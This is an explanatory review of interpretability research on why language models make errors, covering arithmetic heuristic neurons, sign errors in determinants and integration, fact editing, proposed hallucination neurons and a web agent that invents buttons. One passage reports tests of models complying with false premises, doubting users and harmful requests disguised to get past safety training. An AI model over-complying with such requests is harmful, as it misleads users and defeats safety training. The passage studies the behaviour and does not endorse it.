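Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Most of their results concern Llama3-8B, which has a single token for every whole number below 1,000 and so answers in one step. They took activations from a run on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and patched them in one component at a time. They found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network then raise the score of the answer.

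When the researchers replaced everything outside this group with its average activation, the right answer kept 96% of its score relative to the top-scoring token. In the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to compute the answers.

Of these neurons, 91% followed a rule that a person can state. One is most active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those numbers. Others respond to an even operand, a particular last digit or two equal operands. Each neuron whose rule fits 226 − 68 slightly raises the score of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a bag of heuristics. When they silenced every neuron that follows one rule, the other rules still supported the answer, and accuracy on the problems the silenced rule applies to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

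An error can arise without any rule failing outright. Suppose a model is choosing between 158, the correct answer, and 168. Many neurons raise both scores equally because both numbers end in 8. Another twelve neurons raise only the score for 158, and eight raise only the score for 168, each by 0.1, so 158 leads by 0.4. If the twelve respond at 60% of their usual strength, 158 trails by 0.08 and the model answers 168. Returning any three of the twelve to full strength corrects the answer, and there are 220 ways to choose those three.

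Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the sums it got wrong, but together those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit. This suggests that the errors came from weak contributions rather than missing rules. But the model's choice depends on the margin between the right and wrong answers' logits, and the comparison leaves out how strongly the same neurons raised the wrong answer's logit.

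Later studies have found more order among the rules. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that models compute each digit position separately, and suggests that the rough rules may be parts of these digit circuits. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a model of long additions in which noise pushes a carry across a digit boundary, so the answer is off by one. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) likewise finds that activations in carry errors lie near the boundary between neighbouring digits, while those in other errors are scattered.

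*AI-rithmetic* (2026) counted the errors of three leading models from 2025. Most came from shifting one number out of line or mishandling a carry where the digits add up to 9 or 10. These two kinds made up 87.9% of the errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The carry errors were largely consistent with an independent chance of failure at each borderline carry. If that chance is 2%, a sum with ten borderline carries fails 18% of the time. Finding the digit where such a sum went wrong doesn't identify a faulty part of the network.

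Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that Llama-3-8B uses many of the same neurons for symbols, word problems and Python code. Sometimes the model solved a calculation in one form and failed it in another. Copying the activations of at most about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. The failures therefore don't come from a separate set of neurons. But the successful run was about to answer the same calculation, so the copied activations contained the answer, and the repair doesn't show what had gone wrong in the failed run.

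### One wrong sign in a correct calculation

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied sign errors in five open models: Qwen-2.5 (72 billion parameters), Llama-3.3 (70 billion), Gemma-3 (27 billion), Mistral-Small (24 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). In one task, the models computed the determinant of a 4×4 matrix by combining four products with alternating signs. In one solution, Qwen got all four products right but subtracted the third, −120, instead of adding it. It therefore calculated 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323 instead of 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83.

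The other task was integration by parts, which uses the rule

$$\int u\,dv = uv - \int v\,du$$

Each repeated use places a new minus inside the previous one, and a model can lose track of them.

The researchers collected 3,253 solutions, 1,528 with a sign error and 1,725 correct. They used 1,000 of them to choose layers and directions. Before testing the other 2,253, the held-out cases, they fixed six predictions for each model and the criteria for passing. The results met 23 of the 29 criteria they scored. Four of the six misses were for Gemma, and the paper is inconsistent about which Gemma layers the researchers had fixed in advance, so the Gemma results are less secure.

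To find where a model settles on a sign, the researchers replayed each solution up to the token before the sign. They then applied the model's final scoring step to the residual stream after every layer to measure how far the written sign led the other in score. In 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task, this lead peaked in the last quarter of the network. The lead also peaked late for correct signs, except in Gemma's determinants, where it did so for only 36%.

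These shares exclude cases where the final lead was below 2 logits or favoured the other sign, including 377 of the 1,080 determinant errors. Some of those may be near-ties that rounding can tip.

The method detects a preference between the signs only once it is in the form that the output step uses. If a middle layer produced the wrong count of terms, late layers might correctly turn that count into a minus sign. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an inherited error would be visible in the middle of the network. But even when Qwen gets the determinant right, the sign it eventually writes still trails the other by a median of 6.3 logits three quarters of the way through the network. The method clearly misses much of what determines the sign, so a sign that seems to be settled late may only become detectable late.

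### Fixed and amplifying layers

A few late MLP layers contribute most of the written sign's lead, and the same layers do so in both errors and correct solutions. Some of these layers are fixed, meaning they push towards minus whichever sign the model writes. In Qwen's determinants, layer 75 pushes towards minus by an average of 0.72 logits when the model wrongly writes a plus, and by 1.02 when it correctly writes one. Other layers are amplifying, meaning they support whichever sign the model writes. Llama's layer 79 supports a wrong plus by 2.99 logits and a correct one by 3.38.

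Gemma is a partial exception because, in determinants, the effect of its layer 58 depends on whether the answer is correct. The layer pushes against a wrong plus sign by 0.98 logits and towards a correct one by 2.30.

None of these layers pushes towards plus regardless of the written sign. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour minus because people write "−67" but rarely "+67", though they haven't counted signs in training text. They link this bias to there being more minus errors (1,037) than plus errors (491). Yet Qwen, which has the clearest fixed layers, made 102 minus errors and 104 plus errors in determinants. We can't tell how much the bias contributes without knowing how often each sign was correct.

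The pushes add up across layers. In Llama's integration errors, the wrong sign led by an average of 14.61 logits. Removing the strongest layer's push lowered that lead by 3.46, and removing five layers' pushes lowered it by 7.09. In the other four models, no single layer accounted for more than 0.63 logits on held-out errors.

### Reversing the push towards minus

Agarwal and colleagues then tried to change the signs. They took the difference between the output vectors for minus and plus, adjusted it for the final normalisation step, and scaled it to a unit vector $\hat{d}$. At two late layers of each model, they changed the layer's output $h$ to

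$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the layer's push toward one sign over the other. The main results use $\alpha = 3$, which reverses the push and doubles its strength. The table gives the held-out results for $\alpha = 3$.

| Model and task | Wrong minus signs flipped | Right minus signs spoiled | Right plus signs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, determinants | 42 of 121 | 74 of 76 | 0 of 54 |
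| Llama, integration | 13 of 14 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 46 |
| Mistral, determinants | 39 of 114 | 53 of 90 | 26 of 32 |
| Mistral, integration | 39 of 56 | 71 of 91 | 62 of 65 |
| Gemma, determinants | 17 of 41 | 70 of 93 | 6 of 45 |
| Gemma, integration | 15 of 28 | 63 of 150 | no cases |
| Qwen, determinants | 6 of 25 | 49 of 123 | 0 of 18 |
| Qwen, integration | 10 of 25 | 0 of 50 | no cases |
| Phi, determinants | 5 of 122 | 2 of 137 | 1 of 12 |
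| Phi, integration | 3 of 68 | 0 of 93 | 0 of 53 |

The share of wrong minus signs that were flipped ranges from 4% to 93%. Nine of Llama's 42 flips in determinants were not repairs, because the replayed model already had the correct sign.

As a control, equally large pushes in random directions flipped 1 of 923 cases. This is a weak comparison, because $\hat{d}$ is by construction the direction that decides between the two signs, and a random direction barely overlaps with it. A large enough push along $\hat{d}$ should flip almost any sign. The results are more useful for showing how large a push each model needs and what else that push changes.

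In Llama's determinant calculations, the change that flipped about a third of the wrong minus signs also made nearly all the correct minus signs wrong, while leaving every correct plus sign unchanged. The direction therefore distinguishes minus from plus, but not wrong signs from correct ones. Applying the change only at wrong signs would avoid the damage, but an engineer would have to check the solution to find them.

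The researchers used a transplant to test more directly whether the late layers contain something specific to errors. They replaced a layer's output in failing solutions with its average over correct solutions that had the same written sign. On Llama's determinant problems, this corrected 8 of 189 errors at layer 79 and none at layer 77. The result fits the idea that these layers behave alike in success and failure, but doesn't prove it, because an average over many problems can't contain the sign that a particular problem needs. Naganna and colleagues' transplants worked far better, but their donor was always the same sum.

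### Why Phi's signs barely moved

Phi had the largest share of late-settled errors, 97% in determinants and 100% in integration, yet its signs were the hardest to change. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to how widely the decision is spread across the model. About 15 late MLP layers support the wrong sign, and the two they changed supply only 19% of that support in determinants. Replacing the outputs of all 15 layers with averages lowered the wrong sign's lead by only 1.34 logits, perhaps because other parts of the model compensated. The test may also understate the layers' role if the averages came from similar positions, because they would then lean towards minus themselves, as 88% of Phi's errors do.

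The size of the wrong sign's lead explains the failure more directly. In held-out determinants, the change lowered this lead by an average of 9.0 logits in Phi and 4.5 in Llama. Phi's signs still rarely flipped, because its median lead in the first batch was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose that fixed layers are more susceptible to this kind of change than amplifying layers. Their table counts against this, since Llama's layers amplify and it had the highest flip rate.

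Phi's signs can be changed at these layers. With $\alpha = 12$, changing layer 39 alone flipped 29 of 40 integration errors. But that push was larger than the lead in every case, so it overrode the decision without correcting whatever had caused it. Even with a strength calculated separately for each case, the intervention flipped only 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors.

### When constant behaviour is still a fault

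A part that behaves the same way in successful and failed solutions can't explain why one failed and another didn't. Something else must differ, such as the problem or the signal that reaches the part. Qwen's layer 75 is therefore a poor explanation for any particular error.

However, a part can be faulty even if it behaves the same in successes and failures. A shop scale that adds 5 grams to everything is faulty whether or not the extra weight changes the price. Correcting the scale never makes a right price wrong, whereas reversing the push towards minus in Qwen's determinants spoiled 49 of 123 right minus signs. Analysts therefore need to check both whether a part behaves differently in failures and whether changing it does more good than harm. In Qwen's integration problems, changing the push flipped 10 errors and spoiled none of 50 right minus signs. There, the layers' push looks more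 like a removable bias, although the sample is small and has no plus signs to check.

### Editing facts away from where they appear

Phi's signs show that finding where a model makes a decision doesn't guarantee that an engineer can change it there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had already shown the reverse, that researchers can change a fact somewhere other than where they had located it. The paper tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalled correctly, such as the country a university is in.

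To locate a fact, they added noise to the tokens that name its subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of that probability returned. To edit the fact, they changed the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer.

How much restoring a layer's activations helped was a poor guide to how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the restoration results raised this to 94.8%.

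Editing succeeded so often that there was little variation to predict. The average edit achieved 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried several editing methods and harder variants, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and knowing where the fact was located still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They conclude that locating a fact and finding the best place to change it are different questions. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may override information from others.

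The relationship between the located layers and successful edits varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between the located layers and the best layers to edit was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested whether the depth of the located layers predicts when editing them will fix an AI agent's failures. This prediction did not hold for new model families.

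*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that a model's response to a weak push was the best predictor of its response to stronger ones, and that knowing the location added little to the prediction. But extrapolating from a weak push can mislead, because the response isn't always proportional to the push. In Phi, strong pushes lowered the wrong sign's lead by only half to two thirds as much as scaling up the response at $\alpha = 1$ would predict.

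## The search for neurons that cause hallucination

The layers that wrote a wrong sign behaved much the same way when the sign was right. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that do behave differently in failures, becoming unusually active when a language model hallucinates, or gives a plausible but false answer. In each of six models, they could predict false answers from fewer than one neuron in a thousand. Later studies have confirmed that these neurons predict false answers, but most found that other neurons carry much the same information and that silencing the chosen ones doesn't make answers more accurate.

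### How the classifier chooses neurons

Gao and colleagues asked each model every trivia question ten times with random sampling. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, never declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that state the answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" wouldn't dilute the signal.

They scored each MLP neuron by its share of its layer's output. If $h_t$ is the output at token $t$ and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$, the score is

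$$\frac{\|h_t^{(j)}\|}{\|h_t\|}$$

A linear classifier takes these scores, averaged over tokens, and predicts whether the answer is false. Training chooses one weight $\theta_j$ per neuron to minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

The second term, an L1 penalty, raises the loss for every nonzero weight and drives most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons that keep a positive weight H-neurons. They chose $\lambda$ to balance the classifier's accuracy against the model's trivia performance with those neurons silenced, so the procedure already favoured neurons that the model can do without.

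In Gemma-3-4B, a classifier using about 35 H-neurons, or one in 10,000 of the model's neurons, classified new trivia answers with 76.9% accuracy. The same number of random neurons reached 62.0%. On biomedical questions, the H-neurons reached 71.0% and the random neurons 56.0%. Across the six models, H-neurons did worse than random ones only once, in Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things. Random neurons did better than chance in almost every test, which suggests that the signal isn't confined to a few neurons.

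### Turning the neurons up and down

To test for a causal effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often each model complied in four situations: a question with a false premise, a passage with false information, a user who doubts a correct answer, and a harmful request disguised to get past safety training. Compliance generally rose as the factor increased. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, apparently in percentage points per unit of the factor.

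Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response would be false or unsafe. On this view, a model invents an answer because the user asked for one.

The experiment is better evidence about compliance than about hallucination, because none of the four tests measures how often the model gives false answers to ordinary questions. Gao and colleagues also do not describe scaling random neurons for comparison, so part of the effect could come from any disturbance to the network. They acknowledge that suppressing or amplifying the neurons alone is not enough for effective control.

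They also asked when the neurons arise. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and later training teaches it to follow instructions. The classifiers from the finished models still predicted false answers in the versions that had only been pre-trained. Instruction training also changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons, though the difference was large in Mistral-Small and much smaller in some other models. The signal therefore exists before instruction training. Testing whether the neurons also *produce* false answers at that stage would require scaling them in the earlier versions.

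### Why a sparse penalty picks one neuron from a group

An L1 penalty can make a selection look more specific than it is. Suppose neurons A and B are near-copies, both more active in false answers. In one sample of questions, the average difference between false and true answers is 1.00 for A and 1.01 for B. The classifier needs a difference of 2 in its own score, which it can reach in several ways:

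| Weights on A and B | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 and 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.99 and 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| 0 and 1.98 | 1.98 | 3.92 |

The L1 penalty puts all the weight on neuron B because this makes the penalty 1% smaller. If neuron A has the larger difference in another sample, all the weight goes to A. An analyst would name a different neuron each time, although the network hasn't changed. An L2 penalty shares the weight between A and B in both samples. With ten near-copies, L2 gives each a weight of about 0.2, so an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.3 would rank above all ten.

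The classifier needs only one copy of the signal, but the network may use every copy. If neurons A and B carry the same signal and later layers use them equally, silencing B leaves half the signal in place.

### Five checks on the selection

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested for this problem by repeating the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model of the same family. They used three sets of questions: general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedicine (BioASQ) and web searches (NQ-Open). Each time, they selected only two to ten neurons out of 348,160.

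Detection replicated in the study by Cavus and colleagues, who measured it by the AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random false answer above a random true one, where 0.5 is guessing. Gemma scored 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedicine and 0.628 on web searches. Cavus and colleagues describe the first two results as exceeding the original ones, but they compare different measures: how far the AUROC exceeded 0.5, and how far the original accuracy exceeded that of random neurons. Gemma's balanced accuracy was higher than the original accuracy on biomedicine and lower on trivia and web searches.

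They then applied five checks to the chosen neurons. Overlap in the table is the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one.

| What they checked | Result in Gemma 3 4B | Result that would raise concern |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons outside the selection | Above 0.7 for 19 of 22 neurons | Above 0.7 for over 30% of neurons |
| Overlap between selections from resampled data | 0.45 to 0.69 | Below 0.7 |
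| Share of the neurons that an L2 penalty also ranks at the top | 0% to 25% | Below 50% |
| Fall in trivia accuracy when silenced | 2.4 points, against 1.4 for random neurons in the same layers | No more than for random neurons |
| Overlap between selections from different question sets | 0 to 0.29 | Near 0 |

The example with A and B predicts the first three results. The overlap of 0.47 for trivia means that two selections of ten neurons share about six. The correlations would be more informative with a baseline, because ordinary neurons may often have near-copies too. Even if they do, that wouldn't support the claim that the chosen neurons are unique.

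Testing classifiers on question sets other than their own gives the clearest evidence that different neurons carry the same information. The neurons selected for web searches and those selected for biomedicine did not overlap, yet the web-search classifier scored 0.809 on biomedical answers.

### What the drop in accuracy implies

If the H-neurons caused false answers, silencing them should reduce false answers. Instead, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% in Gemma on trivia, and from 48.6% to 47.7% in MedGemma on biomedicine. Both drops from the untouched model were statistically significant. But in MedGemma, accuracy was 50.4% when random neurons were silenced, a larger change than the one Cavus and colleagues attribute to the H-neurons. Doubling the H-neurons' activations also lowered accuracy, by 0.6 points in Gemma and 1.9 in MedGemma. Since silencing and amplifying the H-neurons both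 lowered accuracy, a general disturbance to the model is at least as plausible an explanation as a specific role in hallucination.

The fall doesn't disprove the original claim either. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so a model that stopped guessing and said "I don't know" would lose accuracy while giving fewer false answers. They also included every neuron with a nonzero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues scaled only those with positive weights. A neuron with a negative weight is more active in true answers, so silencing it could lower accuracy. Counting right, false and declined answers separately would settle much of this.

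Cavus and colleagues present their results as refining the H-neuron claim, not refuting it. They argue that the neurons predict false answers and have a causal effect as a group, but aren't the only neurons that could do so. The claims about prediction and non-uniqueness are well supported. The evidence for a causal effect is weaker, because their significance test compares silencing these neurons with leaving the model untouched, not with silencing random neurons.

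The study covers one family of small models and uses only five resamples and rule-of-thumb thresholds. It does not test whether silencing the neurons damages general abilities. One neuron in layer 16 was selected for trivia and biomedicine in Gemma and again in MedGemma. This makes it a good candidate for silencing alone, but nobody has yet done that.

### Silencing hallucination neurons in other models

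Two other groups also found that neurons can predict false answers without controlling them. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained H-neuron classifiers on six subjects, including law, science and computer code, in five models. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject they were trained on but 0.563 on other subjects. One classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so the neurons that signalled errors in code tended to signal correct answers to moral questions. In three of the models, silencing the neurons completely changed the rate of false answers by only 0.19 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

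In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied four models on medical questions. Small groups of carefully chosen neurons predicted false answers better than random groups did, but this advantage disappeared by about 300 neurons from one layer. Changing the chosen neurons moved the models' output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference that could be due to chance. None of 16 comparisons showed a significant advantage for the chosen neurons, although several included fewer than 50 false answers.

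Their detection scores call for some caution because they pool four question sets with very different error rates. PMC-LLaMA gave false answers to 75% of the questions in one set and only 7% in another. A classifier that merely recognised which set a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.76, nearly the reported 0.767, and random neurons could easily carry that information. The other models' scores could more plausibly reflect a real signal, especially Llama-3.1-8B's, which is 0.863, compared with about 0.67 for recognising the set alone.

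The best evidence for the opposite view comes from a study of invented references, *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026). To avoid selecting neurons arbitrarily, the researchers combined L1 and L2 penalties, repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data, and kept only neurons chosen in more than 60% of the repeats. In Qwen2.5-32B, this left 224 neurons for false titles and 78 for false author names, out of 1.77 million.

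Silencing the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and silencing the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Multiplying the title neurons' activations by four cut the share of correct titles to 4.7%. These changes are in the direction expected if the neurons cause hallucination, unlike those in Gemma and MedGemma. But each test asked for only about 100 references, so a gain of 6.5 points is six or seven titles. Silencing the neurons for publication venues made venues less accurate. Across the five parts of a reference, the advantage over silencing random neurons narrowly missed statistical significance.

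### False answers from training statistics

Another explanation of hallucination is statistical and doesn't refer to neurons. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some false answers follow from the statistics of pre-training, whatever the network's design and even if the training text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the argument by comparing the task of generating true statements with that of recognising them.

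Suppose all plausible statements are either valid (the set $V$) or errors (the set $E$). The recognition test mixes valid statements from the training distribution with an equal share of random errors. A language model can take this test if one accepts each statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. The probability that the model generates an error is then at least

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{rec}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

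where $\text{err}_{\text{rec}}$ is its error rate on the recognition test. The term $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the training distribution gives them. Pre-training tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by rescaling those probabilities.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text and a model must name a date, one date is valid and 364 are errors. The model has no information about the date, so it gives each one a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is wrong about the valid half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{rec}}$ is 1/2, and $\delta$ is zero. The bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

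A model can't memorize facts that are missing from its training data. Alan Turing's estimate of the share of missing facts is roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, since those facts could easily have been missing too. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. If a wrong answer loses $L$ points instead, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$, which is 75% for a penalty of 3.

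They tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree, on 4,326 factual questions. For GPT-5, false answers fell from 44% to 14%, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the safer version lower. The accuracy test on silenced neurons has the same weakness, because a small fall in accuracy could have hidden a much larger fall in false answers.

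When Kalai and colleagues included the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models they tested. This shows that the scoring rule can reward or punish caution, but not how much less often models would hallucinate if developers changed their benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes evaluations as setting the wrong incentives, not as directly causing hallucinations.

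### How the two explanations fit together

Gao and colleagues cite the statistical argument to support their claim that H-neurons arise in pre-training. The argument is compatible with that claim, but it gives no reason to expect a small group of neurons. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, notes that the analysis doesn't rely on properties of transformers. The analysis would apply equally to a network in which the tendency to guess was spread over every neuron.

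No change to existing neurons, including silencing them, can supply a birthday that the model never saw. At best, it can make the model say "I don't know" instead of guessing. This is consistent with the bound, which applies only while the model's probabilities match those of its training text. H-neurons could therefore still affect whether a model guesses, even though the guess is usually wrong because the model lacks the information.

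References to publications differ from birthdays because most publications appear many times in training text. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pre-trained models to invent references, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may represent them poorly. Invented references are therefore a more promising place than birthdays to look for a fault inside the network. Chen and colleagues measured small gains on references, and that measurement is worth repeating on a larger sample.

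## A web agent that invents buttons

An invented button is easier to spot than an invented reference, because it can be checked against the web page instead of the literature. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied this error in a web agent, a program in which a language model operates a browser one action at a time. They could not trace the error to any component, but shifting the residual stream along a single direction removed most of the invented actions they tested.

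The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 28 layers. At each step, the prompt contains the task, a simplified copy of the page, the agent's last few actions and a list of the available actions, with an instruction in capital letters to choose only from that list. The model writes one sentence of reasoning and then an action. The action includes a selector, which is text that identifies an element of the page. Aghzal and colleagues count an action as invented if it isn't on the list.

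The agent ran on live websites for 300 episodes of at most ten page interactions each. It took 2,071 actions, 32.6% of them invented. In one episode, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, a used-car site. It tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

Many of the invented actions follow this pattern. The researchers applied the model's final scoring step to its later layers and found that layers 21 to 27 favoured words like "Search", "Find" and "Explore". At layer 24, the top word was often Chinese for "search". The invented name therefore seems to come from a general plan for the task rather than a misreading of the page's text.

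### Disturbing and repairing components

Aghzal and colleagues first tried to make valid actions fail. They intervened at the token where the selector's text begins, multiplying the output of one MLP block at a time by ten and, separately, adding random noise to each attention head. Most of these changes had little effect. When an action did fail, the result usually didn't look like a natural error. Amplifying the MLP in layer 15 turned one valid selector into "VA R-1000000000...", whereas a natural error looks like "Search make, model, or keyword".

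This comparison uses a few examples instead of a count, and one of the broken selectors, "guides", could pass for a real link. A tenfold increase is also so far outside a block's normal range that garbled output is weak evidence of what the block does at its usual strength.

The researchers then tried to repair invented actions by strengthening groups of attention heads and weakening groups of MLP blocks, because earlier research had traced some hallucinations to MLP blocks that outweigh attention. The best of more than 40 combinations tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the MLP outputs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. If those rates held for all actions, the share of invented ones would fall only from 32.6% to 31.3%. Tripling the output of the heads in layer 27 as well broke 27.6% of valid actions.

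The researchers used activation patching on cases where the invented selector began with "Search", adding noise to one part of the prompt at a time. Noise in the task description left the probability of "Search" at 0.67, but noise in the action list lowered it to 0.33. This suggests that the list helps produce a selector that isn't on it. The experiment doesn't show whether the list's length, order or wording is responsible. The list is also probably the longest part they disturbed, so noise there destroys the most information.

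The largest recovery from restoring the original activations, 0.36, came from the residual stream at layer 27. This is less informative than it looks, because layer 27 is the last layer (numbering starts at 0) and restoring it puts back the original output. As expected, restoring it brings the probability to about 0.68 whether the noise was in the list or in the task description. Restoring a single attention or MLP block recovered at most 0.075, about a fifth as much, which fits a computation spread over many blocks.

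That recovery is also why the researchers chose layer 27 for a search with a sparse autoencoder. They found no feature that explained the errors, but a middle layer would have been a better place to look.

### Why two runs stop being comparable

Valid and invented actions come from different pages, tasks and histories, so Aghzal and colleagues tried to construct matched pairs of runs for patching. They removed the action the agent had correctly chosen from the list and reran the step. The agent invented an action in only 38% of the reruns.

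The paired runs then diverged. At the next step, they chose the same element 28% of the time, and their pages shared only about half of their words. An agent's actions change its later inputs, so patching between the runs at that point would also copy differences in page and history.

This shifting baseline is mainly a problem after the first step. In the 38% of pairs that produced an invented action, the two first-step prompts differ by one list entry. An analyst could patch between those prompts to test directly how a missing button leads the model to invent one.

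The input that matters also varies between steps. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same selector before and could copy it from its history, so noise in the action list didn't change its choice. The same noise did change its choice when the selector appeared only in the list.

### Predicting the error and steering away from it

Aghzal and colleagues had more success with a linear probe, which they trained on 1,433 actions to tell invented actions from valid ones. The probe's input was the residual stream at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. At layer 18, the probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on new episodes, where 0.5 would be guessing.

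The researchers conclude that the model's choice of an invented action is already fixed by then. But the probe could instead be detecting conditions that make errors likely, such as a page without a search box.

To steer the model, they scaled a probe's direction to a unit vector $\hat{v}$ pointing towards valid actions and added $\alpha\hat{v}$ to the residual stream. For selected directions, the table gives the setting that fixed the most invented actions.

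| Source of the direction | Strength $\alpha$ | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, layer 18 | 40 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of the selector field, layer 17 | 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of the selector's text, layer 18 | 20 | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Start of the selector field, layer 17, tested on a new prompt format | 40 | 58.1% | 7.0% |

The early prediction and the 85% repair rate come from different directions. The direction from the end of the prompt fixed fewer than half of the errors.

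Applying the best direction to every action would lower the share of invented actions from 32.6% to about 9.5%, and half of the remaining errors would be new. The strength also has to be right, because at $\alpha = 80$ the same direction fixed nothing and broke 96.9% of valid actions.

For the last row, the researchers changed the action list from JSON, a structured data format, to a numbered list and kept the tasks and selectors the same. The direction fixed far fewer errors, and the probes became less accurate. The percentages match 35 of 41 errors fixed in the old format and 18 of 31 in the new one. These samples are small, but chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large.

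The paper counts an error as fixed if the new action is on the list, even if the agent looking for a Tesla clicks a link to job vacancies. The paper also reports no comparison with random directions, which matters especially for this model. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B's choice between calling a tool, asking for information, answering and declining. Their chosen directions produced a net gain of 79 correct decisions out of 548, but ten random directions of the same size produced an average gain of 25 and a maximum of 50. Any sufficiently large push might produce some of the web agent's improvement.

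### Many contributors to one direction

An error can be spread over many components and still lie along a single direction. Like the margin, the residual stream's position along $\hat{v}$ is a sum with one term per block, and 36 attention and MLP blocks have contributed to it by the end of layer 17. Suppose each block moves the stream 1 unit towards an invented action. Removing one block leaves 35 units, so an analyst who tests blocks separately finds none that accounts for the error. A single intervention that moves the stream 40 units the other way more than offsets all 36 contributions.

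The gap between fixing 8.9% and fixing 85% exaggerates the advantage of directions over components, though. The component repairs acted where the selector's text begins, and steering at that position fixed only 46.3% and broke more valid actions. Also, scaling a component can only strengthen or weaken what it already writes, whereas steering can add a signal that no component wrote. The failed repairs show that none of the tested groups controls the error at that token, but a small group could still be responsible earlier, when the model is forming its plan.

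The difference between the average streams for invented and valid actions is always a single direction, whatever causes the errors, so its compactness alone is weak evidence that the network has a unit for inventing buttons.

### Is the direction a cause, a summary or a lever?

The direction is a cause if natural differences along it lead the model to invent buttons. It is only a summary if it reflects those differences but later layers don't use it. It is a lever if pushing along it changes the output, whether or not natural errors arise that way.

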